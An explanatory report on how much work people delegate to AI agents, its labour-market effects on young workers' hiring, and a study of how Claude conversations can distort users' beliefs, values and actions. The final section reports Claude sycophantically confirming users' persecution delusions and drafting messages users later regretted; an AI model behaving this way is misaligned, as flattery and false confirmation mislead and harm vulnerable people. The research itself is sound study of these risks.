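Autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the average gap was 0.37 points on the five-point scale. About a third of the gap came from a different mix of outputs, and the rest came from people delegating more of the work within the same kind of task. The clearest example is blog posts and articles, which took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation but a single human prompt in the median Claude Code session.

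People might also trust a stronger model more. Opus, Anthropic's more capable model line, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But when Anthropic compared only sessions that used the smaller Sonnet models, a gap of 0.26 points remained. It concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. If so, a company can change how much people delegate by redesigning a product, without changing what the AI can do.

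The comparison can't show whether the product causes the delegation, because people choose which product to use. Someone who writes blog posts in a coding agent is probably more comfortable handing over work than most chat users. A single prompt with a detailed outline may also contain more of the writer's judgement than 13 short messages complaining about tone.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. A difference of 0.37 seems small beside the change from 13 rounds to one, and going from 1 to 2 on the scale may not mean the same loss of control as going from 4 to 5. The score is more useful for ranking products and tasks than for measuring how much decision-making people have given up.

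Tokens are easier to count, and their use rises with autonomy to some extent. Across the kinds of output in chat and Cowork, average autonomy and typical token use had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Token counts are a worse guide to how much a decision matters. Pharmacists earn about three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A two-line answer about whether two drugs are safe together can have more serious consequences than a long table of figures.

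### Who makes the decisions in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to counting decisions themselves. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a model lists the meaningful decisions, divides them into planning (what to do and what counts as finished) and execution (how to do it), and attributes each one to the user or to Claude.

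On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The typical session had about four prompts. Each prompt led to an average of around 10 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and 2,400 words of output. Claude took about eight actions per prompt in sessions where users made more than 80% of execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of planning decisions.

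People mostly still set the goals, which is somewhat reassuring, but execution decisions can also matter a great deal. When the bookkeeper plans to send reminders to late payers, the agent must decide whether a payment with the wrong reference number counts as paid. If it gets this wrong, a customer who paid on time gets a demand for money. The classifier gives that decision the same weight as the choice of a file name. The 70% figure is also an average over seven months, so it can't by itself show whether people's share of planning is falling.

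Claude did more work per prompt for users with more expertise, so these measures can't be read simply as a warning. Each prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output in typical novice sessions, and about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Claude rated expertise by how well each user seemed to understand the task, not how well they could program. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can rate as an expert without knowing the programming language.

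The people who delegated the most work per instruction were often those who understood the work best. Their sessions also went better. On Anthropic's strictest measure, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions and people rated intermediate or higher in 28–33%. A rise in actions per prompt could equally mean that users have stopped paying attention or that they have become better at giving instructions.

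Some of this pattern may come from the method. Claude inferred expertise partly from how precisely people worded their directions, and a precise prompt lets an agent do more before asking a question. Anthropic still found more actions and output at each higher level of expertise after controlling for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's occupation. The company could not see whether people used the code after the session ended.

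The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which software starts Claude Code without a person directing it. Anthropic says this makes up a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues similarly exclude batch scripts from their running times. These exclusions make sense in studies of how people work with agents, but they remove the cases where people are least involved, much as the chat records don't cover the bookkeeper's program once it runs on its own.

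### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Usage records can't show what happens to a workplace once agents do much of its work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reports on the company's own staff. It combines employment and usage records with surveys, calendar data and 17 in-depth interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article by the Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻.

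By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains the calculation. The study adds up the running time of sessions that employees directed, leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, and divides by total employee hours, assuming a 40-hour week. At that ratio, agents worked 240 hours per employee per week, so the ratio would fall to four to one if employees actually worked 60 hours. The ratio would also be too high if waits for a person of less than 30 minutes counted as agent time. 华尔街见闻 notes that the August figure excludes fully autonomous agents, so the total for all agents would be higher.

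An hour of agent time also isn't equivalent to an hour of human work. An agent might finish in ten minutes what would take a person a day, or spend all night on a problem a colleague could have solved with one question. The average also hides large differences. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to one in the research organisation.

Output rose along with agent use. Engineers submitted about five times as many code changes as six months earlier, and Wilmers and colleagues found that individual employees' output increased after they adopted new AI tools. According to the Korean summary, 192 engineers who had adopted agents wrote much more additional code than 74 who had not. Employees chose when to adopt the tools, so the most productive may have done so first. Token Runner quotes the study's caution that more code "does not necessarily mean better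 code or business impact".

Juniors also fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. Because the total was growing, the number of juniors could still have risen. If the technical staff had tripled from 100 to 300, for example, the number of juniors would have doubled from 21 to 42. Even so, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude likewise described reduced hiring but few layoffs.

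It is uncertain how far any of this applies elsewhere. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic "could be a leading indicator" for the wider economy. But Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier study that its engineers were in a "privileged position", with early access to new tools. OpenAI sets no limit on how much its staff use AI, and both companies sell the products whose adoption they measure. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) relays a *Guardian* story in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before an expected stock market listing.

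AI companies are better evidence of how work can change than of when it will change elsewhere. There is some evidence that other firms will follow OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex use at outside organisations in June 2026 looked much like use inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025, with engineers well ahead of everyone else, so other firms may be less than a year behind. But most of them lack OpenAI's training, cheap access and enthusiasm for its own product, and they may stay at that stage for much longer.

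### The limits of human review

The workforce study's most important finding for the question of human influence is Wilmers and colleagues' estimate that non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a commentary on the study, gives figures by department, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. A week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research.

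An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9% of the agents' output, and if that output doubled, the share would halve. People can add agents much faster than they can increase their reading speed, so the share that anyone checks closely is likely to fall as delegation grows.

People don't need to read everything an agent writes. Tests can catch many faults in code, and much of what an agent writes while working is probably of no interest once the job is done. Managers have never read everything their staff write. They set goals, check samples and step in when something looks wrong, and large organisations function reasonably well that way. On this view, employees who supervise agents have been promoted and have more influence over the company's work than before.

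The comparison with managers is imperfect because human staff may notice a problem that the manager missed and refuse to go along with it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing this kind of check. When agents replace the staff, the manager may be the only person left who could object, and has time to review only a small part of the work.

Employees at Anthropic have responded by managing their agents more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the share of interactive sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. According to Hochstein, meta-work includes using agents to check other agents' output and to sort requests for human attention. This makes the volume manageable, but people then depend on an AI system to identify what needs their judgement. One engineer complained that the agents ask for trivial help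 as urgently as they report real trouble.

So far there is little sign that quality has suffered. The Korean summary reports that engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This is useful evidence, but engineers have to notice a fault before they can respond to it. The rate for agents' code could be no higher because agents write code as well as people do, or because nobody has looked closely enough to find the extra mistakes.

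Good review also depends on people who understand the work. Hochstein points out that senior engineers begin as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run short of seniors. The Claude Code study found that people with a working grasp of a subject got much better results than novices. If fewer people gain that experience, the number of capable reviewers could shrink while the amount of work to review grows. This would take years, and none of the measures of agent activity would detect it.

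Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce review. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in employees' Claude sessions. Those waits show that people are still involved, but they look like waste to a firm that wants more output, and the easiest way to remove them is to let agents continue without asking. A fall in the 80% figure could therefore mean that people are answering faster or that agents no longer need their answers to continue.

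## What usage data show about jobs, hiring and pay

Measures of delegated work describe tasks, but employers hire and pay people for whole jobs. If AI takes over half of a bookkeeper's tasks, the firm might cut the job, or it might keep the bookkeeper and take on more clients. To find out which is happening, researchers estimate how much of each occupation AI could affect, then check whether people in the occupations it could affect most are doing worse than other workers.

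### From tasks to occupations

Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could in principle speed up substantially. The most widely used ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), which scored the tasks in the O*NET catalogue. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. A task can therefore score 1 even if a person still has to do half the work.

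Observed exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with an AI system, according to usage data. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026) introduced the measure. A task counts only if a language model could theoretically do it and Claude's records contain enough work-related use of Claude for it. Anthropic gives automated use full weight and augmentation half, then averages over the occupation's tasks, giving more weight to those that take up more working time.

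The table works through a simplified version of the bookkeeper's occupation, with invented figures.

| Task | Share of working time | Theoretical score | Use seen in the records | Observed score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entering invoices | 30% | 1 | Automation | 1 |
| Matching payments to bank statements | 30% | 0.5 | Augmentation | 0.5 |
| Writing monthly reports | 20% | 1 | Too little to count | 0 |
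| Handling cash and post | 20% | 0 | None | 0 |

Theoretical exposure = (0.3 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 65%

Observed exposure = (0.3 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.2 × 0) = 45%

If bookkeepers stopped working through bank statements with Claude and handed them over to it instead, observed exposure would rise from 45% to 60%, even though AI had not spread to any new task. The measure is therefore sensitive to delegation, which is useful for studying influence, but it also has the same weaknesses as the automation share, including the effect of changing classifiers.

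The gap between the two measures is wide. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had no observed exposure.

Some of the gap exists because laws, software requirements and the need for human checks can delay adoption. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, for example, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Part of the gap may not be real, because a customer service department that runs entirely on ChatGPT adds nothing to observed exposure. The theoretical ratings are also dated, since they reflect what language models could do in early 2023.

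Anthropic compared observed exposure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, but showed no such relationship with theoretical exposure. Anthropic regards this as some validation, but it is weak because the projections are forecasts, and Anthropic notes in the same paper that the government's past forecasts added little to a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

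### GDPval

Exposure scores are based on judgements of what a model could do, or on records of what people asked it to do. GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, instead measures the quality of the finished work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, typically to produce something such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same field compare the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

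Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that models matched or outperformed the professionals nearly half the time in the first results. Those results are for 2025 models, which newer ones have since overtaken.

GDPval is better evidence about what firms could delegate to AI than about how many people they will need. A score near 50% does not mean that AI could do half of these people's jobs. Each GDPval task comes with clear instructions, whereas professionals spend much of their day finding out what a client wants or noticing that a request makes no sense. Employers also can't tell in advance which half of the model's work will be good enough, so someone has to check all of it.

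### Anthropic's unemployment test

To look for effects on employment, Anthropic matched its observed exposure scores to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. It compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure. Just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the exposed group already earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of its members had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group.

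Because of these differences, Anthropic used a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how the gap between the groups changed. Suppose unemployment rose from 3.0% to 3.6% among exposed workers and from 5.0% to 5.4% among the rest. The estimated effect would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 percentage points. The method assumes that without AI the two rates would have moved together. That assumption failed during the pandemic, when unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers, many of whom had to work in person. A downturn in restaurants today could similarly hide job losses among programmers in the estimate.

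Anthropic found that the gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and the small rise it measured was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It estimates that the method could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point, so a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6% should be visible. The most exposed 10% of all workers make up two fifths of that group, so if they all lost their jobs, the group's unemployment rate would rise to 43%.

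The test could still miss substantial harm. The US labour force is roughly 170 million people, so the most exposed quarter is over 40 million, and the number of them who are unemployed could rise by about 400,000 before the test reliably detected it. The test also would not show that AI had caused a rise in unemployment if the rise affected exposed and unexposed workers equally. People count as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one, so a programmer who gives up looking or settles for a worse job doesn't raise the rate.

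Anthropic chose unemployment as its priority because an unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one, which makes unemployment a fairly direct measure of economic harm. It measures influence less directly, because someone who moves from a skilled job to one where they are easily replaced loses bargaining power without becoming unemployed.

Young people are especially easy to miss because many have never had a job, so the survey has no previous occupation to record. Anthropic therefore also measured the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month. The rate stayed at about 2% for unexposed occupations and fell by about half a percentage point for the most exposed ones. The two rates diverged in 2024. The average rate of entry into exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022.

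Anthropic describes this result as "just barely statistically significant" and found no such fall among older workers. The people who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, found work elsewhere or returned to education. This result would be weak evidence on its own, but several other researchers have found something similar.

### The July 2026 update

Lichtenberg (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, reports on a July 2026 essay by Peter McCrory, who holds that post. Using newer government data, McCrory again found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. Overall unemployment was 4.2% in June, and he did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year.

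His explanation was that AI's abilities remain uneven. Claude did not handle all the tasks of even one O*NET occupation, and complex work still needed people to direct it and catch mistakes. However, he found that hiring of young people into jobs highly exposed to AI had slowed over the past year.

Lichtenberg presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. McCrory's figures suggest the one-year end of that forecast was wrong, but the five-year end is 2030, and low unemployment in 2026 is weak evidence about what will happen by then. McCrory conceded that the outlook would change if AI began to automate innovation. It is mildly reassuring about the research that an employee published findings awkward for the chief executive, though a company that sells AI to employers also has reason to welcome news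 that its product isn't causing unemployment.

### Evidence from payrolls

The most detailed outside evidence comes from Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who use records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million US workers. Their main sample covers the same firms throughout, from January 2021 to June 2026, and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

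The employment data show no widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms studied grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, while it grew by about 10% in the other three.

From those figures, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate a shortfall of 19%. For every 100 young people in exposed occupations in November 2022, there would have been 110 in June 2026 if their employment had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. There were 89, which is 19% fewer. Nearly half of the shortfall reflects employment growth among those peers. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

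Firms produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many left. The economists used Anthropic's own classification of tasks to compare occupations by how people used Claude. Declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used it to automate work. Employment was flat or rising, particularly among experienced staff, in occupations where people mostly used it to complement their own work.

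This is the best evidence so far that the automation share is related to changes in employment, but it doesn't yet show that the share gives early warning. The main results classify occupations using data Anthropic released in March 2025, more than two years after the start of the period over which the economists measured the decline. A stronger test would check whether the automation share at one date predicted later falls in employment better than theoretical exposure did. The Index is now old enough for that test.

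In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary published with the new results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they describe a pattern and have not established its cause. The evidence that AI is the cause is fairly good. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Young workers are also affected much more than their experienced colleagues, which interest rates and remote work would not obviously explain.

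There is also a substantial case against AI as the cause. Some of the differences between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT's release. Controlling for education also shrinks the gap. Graduates might be struggling for some other reason, but AI could still be responsible if it is best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. National surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical firms and have more workers in exposed occupations.

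A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that researchers in the United States and Britain have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year, which slightly weakens the case that AI caused these effects. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as tough as one in a major recession.

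Base pay, by contrast, has shown little effect so far. Employers in the payroll study adjusted the number of workers and left salaries largely alone, though the study's measure of pay excludes bonuses and stock. Pay can also hold steady for people with jobs while workers as a whole receive a falling share of income. If a firm's revenue doubles from $10 million to $20 million while its wage bill stays at $5 million, nobody needs to take a pay cut, but wages fall from 50% of revenue to 25%. In an economy full of such firms, workers would be relatively disempowered even though salary data showed no decline.

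### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, reported on white-collar employment as a whole. According to the Axios article *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), they found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers say the gap is mostly made up of workers whom employers never hired in the first place.

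The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend line. The gap is less than 5% of white-collar employment, so it would almost disappear if annual growth after 2019 would have been about 0.7 percentage points lower even without AI. Regardless of the trend line, the number of white-collar jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But the fall followed a burst of pandemic-era hiring, so some of it may be a return to normal.

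The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of that hiring boom may have contributed. The report's subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute's website is less cautious, referring to "how AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers". The decline they found is modest. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, and it was almost unchanged in the economy as a whole.

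### Why the findings differ

| | Compared groups | Outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Most exposed quarter and workers with no exposure | Unemployment | No clear change |
| Anthropic | The same occupations, ages 22–25 | New job starts | 14% lower in exposed occupations |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More and less exposed occupations, ages 22–25 | Number employed | 19% shortfall |
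| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | White-collar jobs and their earlier trend | Number of jobs | 1.5 million missing |

The flat unemployment rate Anthropic found and the 19% shortfall in young workers can easily both be true. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of workers in exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall among them is about 1.5% of those occupations' workforce. If a third of the missing workers are unemployed and the rest are studying or doing other jobs, unemployment in the exposed group rises by about half a percentage point, which Anthropic's method would probably miss.

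The 14% and the 19% also measure different things. The 14% is a fall in how often young people start jobs, averaged over several years, while the 19% concerns how many are employed at one date. Their similar size is largely a coincidence, but their agreement on direction is still informative because one comes from a household survey and the other from employers' payrolls.

Employment in the most exposed occupations grew at ADP's clients, which is hard to reconcile with Burning Glass and RAISE US's finding that white-collar employment shrank nationally. The two studies use different job categories and starting dates. The payroll sample also includes only firms that survived the whole period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that these firms grew faster than national employment, so the payroll data may understate weakness in the wider economy. Alternatively, the white-collar decline may have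 little to do with AI.

The evidence is fairly strong that hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI has weakened, though unemployment figures do not show it. The evidence that AI is part of the reason is moderately good, and the evidence that AI has reduced overall employment so far is weak.

### Hiring at companies that use Claude

Interviews can help explain why hiring would fall without mass layoffs. For *Working with AI*, Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that about two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that had expected to grow and found they could do so without adding staff. About a third came from not replacing people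 who resigned.

The individual cases are more striking than the averages. One company had an AI agent check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could use AI to query the company's databases themselves. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending those queries. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic had similarly shifted away from hiring junior technical staff.

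Layoff counts also leave out people who work for a company without being its employees. Nine of the companies had reduced outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. If a contractor in Manila then dismisses its staff, the American client has made no layoffs, and US employment statistics don't change. In *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, Faisal (2026) reports that offshore contractors were among the first affected.

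These companies are a poor guide to how common any of this is, because all of them were paying customers of Anthropic, which selected them for variety rather than to represent the economy. The group excludes firms that gave up on AI and firms whose competitors used it to drive them out of business. A manager's claim that the company would have hired more people without AI is also hard to check, and managers may prefer to attribute a hiring freeze to AI rather than to weak sales.

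Still, the interviews fit the payroll data well, and they suggest why this kind of change meets so little resistance. A layoff has identifiable victims, who may have a union, a legal claim or sympathetic colleagues. Neely observes that a hiring freeze needs no announcement and leaves nobody to object. The people it harms are mostly strangers to the firm, and few will know they would otherwise have been hired.

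Reduced hiring can also weaken the bargaining position of people who still have jobs. Irwin and Brown quote the economic adviser Gene Sperling, who argues that "tighter job markets give workers options" and so help them demand better pay and conditions. When openings are scarce, an employee's threat to leave is less convincing, which reduces the kind of leverage on which the disempowerment argument depends.

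The interviews also suggest who gains from AI. According to Huxiu, 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs, and 7% directly benefited employees. Only 1% gave employees more rest. One executive discovered that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them so that they could walk their dogs. Those employees had some influence over how to use the gains, but only while their employer didn't know about them.

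### What Claude's users expect

Workers who use Claude heavily are more positive than you would expect from the hiring figures. In April 2026, Anthropic launched the Economic Index Survey, which asks Claude users about their work and links the answers to their usage. Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left a linked sample of about 9,700 people.

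Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time. Anthropic notes that this is slightly below the usual annual rate of job loss in the United States, though it may still be high for a group of mostly professionals. Of those who did expect to lose their jobs, 38% gave AI as a reason, or about 4% of the whole sample.

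Respondents worried more about other people's jobs than their own. More than a third saw a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within the year. Early-career respondents were the most concerned about job loss and gave the highest estimates of how much of their work AI could do. These fears match the payroll data, at least in direction.

Most surprisingly, respondents with a higher automation share, meaning they delegated more of their work to AI, were more optimistic about its effect on all six aspects of work in the survey: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction. The difference was largest for pay and finding a new job.

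Heavy delegators may be right, since they know better than most people what AI can do and may already be getting more done. Across the whole sample, 86% said AI had made them faster and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. People who automated more were more likely to say their skills had become more valuable. If firms reward staff who direct AI well, heavy delegators should be the ones to benefit.

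Selection could also produce this result, since people who like AI may both delegate more to it and expect better things from it. Anthropic tried to allow for this by comparing people who had used Claude for similar lengths of time, and the relationship hardly changed. But length of use is a crude measure of enthusiasm, since an early user might have signed up out of curiosity or because an employer insisted.

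The sample also misses many of the people most likely to be pessimistic. It would not include someone who lost a job to AI and stopped using Claude, or a graduate who never got a job in which they would have used it. Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of US employment, and managers made up 23%, compared with 7%. Only 12% of respondents were women. Even if every respondent's forecast about their own career were correct, the survey could not show that delegation was good for workers in general. For example, a senior programmer may benefit from delegating because the firm no longer needs two juniors.

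### Learning and lost skill

The survey also asked about learning, which bears on whether people could take back the work they delegate. About 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as everyone else. If handing over whole tasks stopped people from learning, one might expect heavy delegators to say this less often.

Anthropic warns that the result does not rule out lost skill. People are reporting their own learning and may judge it poorly. They can also lose some skills while learning others. After a year of delegating the accounts, the bookkeeper might have learned a lot about tax law and instructing agents but be much slower to find a ledger error without help. The bookkeeper could truthfully report learning more and having more valuable skills, and the firm would discover the loss only when the agent was unavailable or wrong.

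To detect that loss, researchers would have to test how well people do the work without AI, before and after a long period of delegating it, and compare them with people who kept doing it themselves. Usage logs and payroll records don't contain such test results.

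## Direct measurement of human influence in AI use

Usage logs contain some direct evidence about influence. People bring Claude their quarrels, health worries and moral doubts as well as their work, and the replies can change what they believe and do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations for such effects. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, supervised the project and had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study is much more closely connected to the disempowerment argument than anything in the Economic Index.

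### Three kinds of distortion

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort this person's view of reality by convincing them that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by subtly pressuring them to put economic needs above the environment. Or the person might ask the AI to draft a public comment and submit one that misstates their position, which would distort their action.

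Researchers can rarely tell a user's values from a transcript, so the study mostly measures situational disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and explains the illness. That power creates the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor does not disempower patients.

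Deferring to an AI does not in itself count as disempowerment. Losing a skill counts only if it affects how well people understand the world or act on their values. This makes the measure very different from the automation share. Someone who hands Claude a whole spreadsheet has automated the task with no distortion, while someone who spends an hour asking Claude whether their partner is a bad person might count as augmenting but has let Claude make a moral judgement for them.

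| Level | Reality | Value judgements | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Claude is accurate and corrects mistakes | Claude helps users clarify their own values | Users keep control, and Claude helps with minor or technical tasks |
| Mild | Claude flatters, or lets a small error pass | Users occasionally ask for Claude's opinion | Users ask for advice on minor decisions |
| Moderate | Claude supports a questionable belief | Users regularly ask Claude what is right or wrong | Users regularly hand over some significant decisions |
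| Severe | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | Users systematically leave moral judgement to Claude | Users hand over many decisions in different parts of life |

The reality scale mostly measures Claude's behaviour, while the other two mostly measure the user's. Anthropic could lower scores on the reality scale by making Claude less flattering. Scores on the other two could rise without any change in the model if more people began asking it how to live.

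Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors" that they expected to make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a personal crisis or isolation. Distortion potential rose with each factor. Signs of actual harm also rose with each, most strongly with attachment and with treating the AI as an authority.

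### How often it happens

The conversations came from consumer accounts on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The rate was roughly 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about 1 in 300.

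The order seems to reverse once moderate cases are included. Sharma and colleagues analysed 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, compared with 7,883 for value judgement distortion and 7,200 for reality distortion. People fairly often let Claude make individual decisions for them, though they rarely let it direct their lives as a whole.

Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of conversations about healthcare or about society and culture. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations, and its rate was below 1%. The overall average therefore depends heavily on how many people use the chat for coding, and it rises when programmers move to Claude Code even if every other conversation stays the same.

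Claude distorted users' beliefs about reality mainly by agreeing with them and seldom by inventing things. Users asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. In some severe cases, Claude answered elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In severe cases of action distortion, it wrote complete romantic messages and told users how many hours to wait before sending them.

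In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Most of these users still held the belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, the user had acted on Claude's guidance in a way that did not fit their values. Many of these users had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may not return to the chat to say so.

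In validation, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The screening step also missed at least a tenth of the moderate and severe conversations, so the reported rates are too low.

False alarms would make the reported rates too high. The rate of severe reality distortion amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If Claude wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, it would produce about 750 false cases. Some errors were obvious, such as including users who made Claude call *them* master in the category for users who treat Claude as their master. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. The differences between topics are more reliable, because classifier errors are unlikely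 to explain a gap as wide as the one between relationships and software.

### The trend and the ratings

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues measured the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

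They applied the same classifier to the whole period, which avoids the main problem with comparing automation shares between editions of the Economic Index. A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain the rise, because rates also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the new models to fully explain it.

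The people giving ratings may have changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have distortion potential and 300 are complaints about broken code. If better models cut those complaints to 100, the share with distortion potential rises from 5% to 6.25%, even though there are still only 50 such conversations. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. The trend is therefore a good reason to keep measuring, but only weak evidence that Claude was distorting more people's judgement.

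Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. Conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs also got above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average only where value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, probably because those users had often noticed and regretted it. A company that relied on user satisfaction to detect lost influence would therefore miss many important cases.

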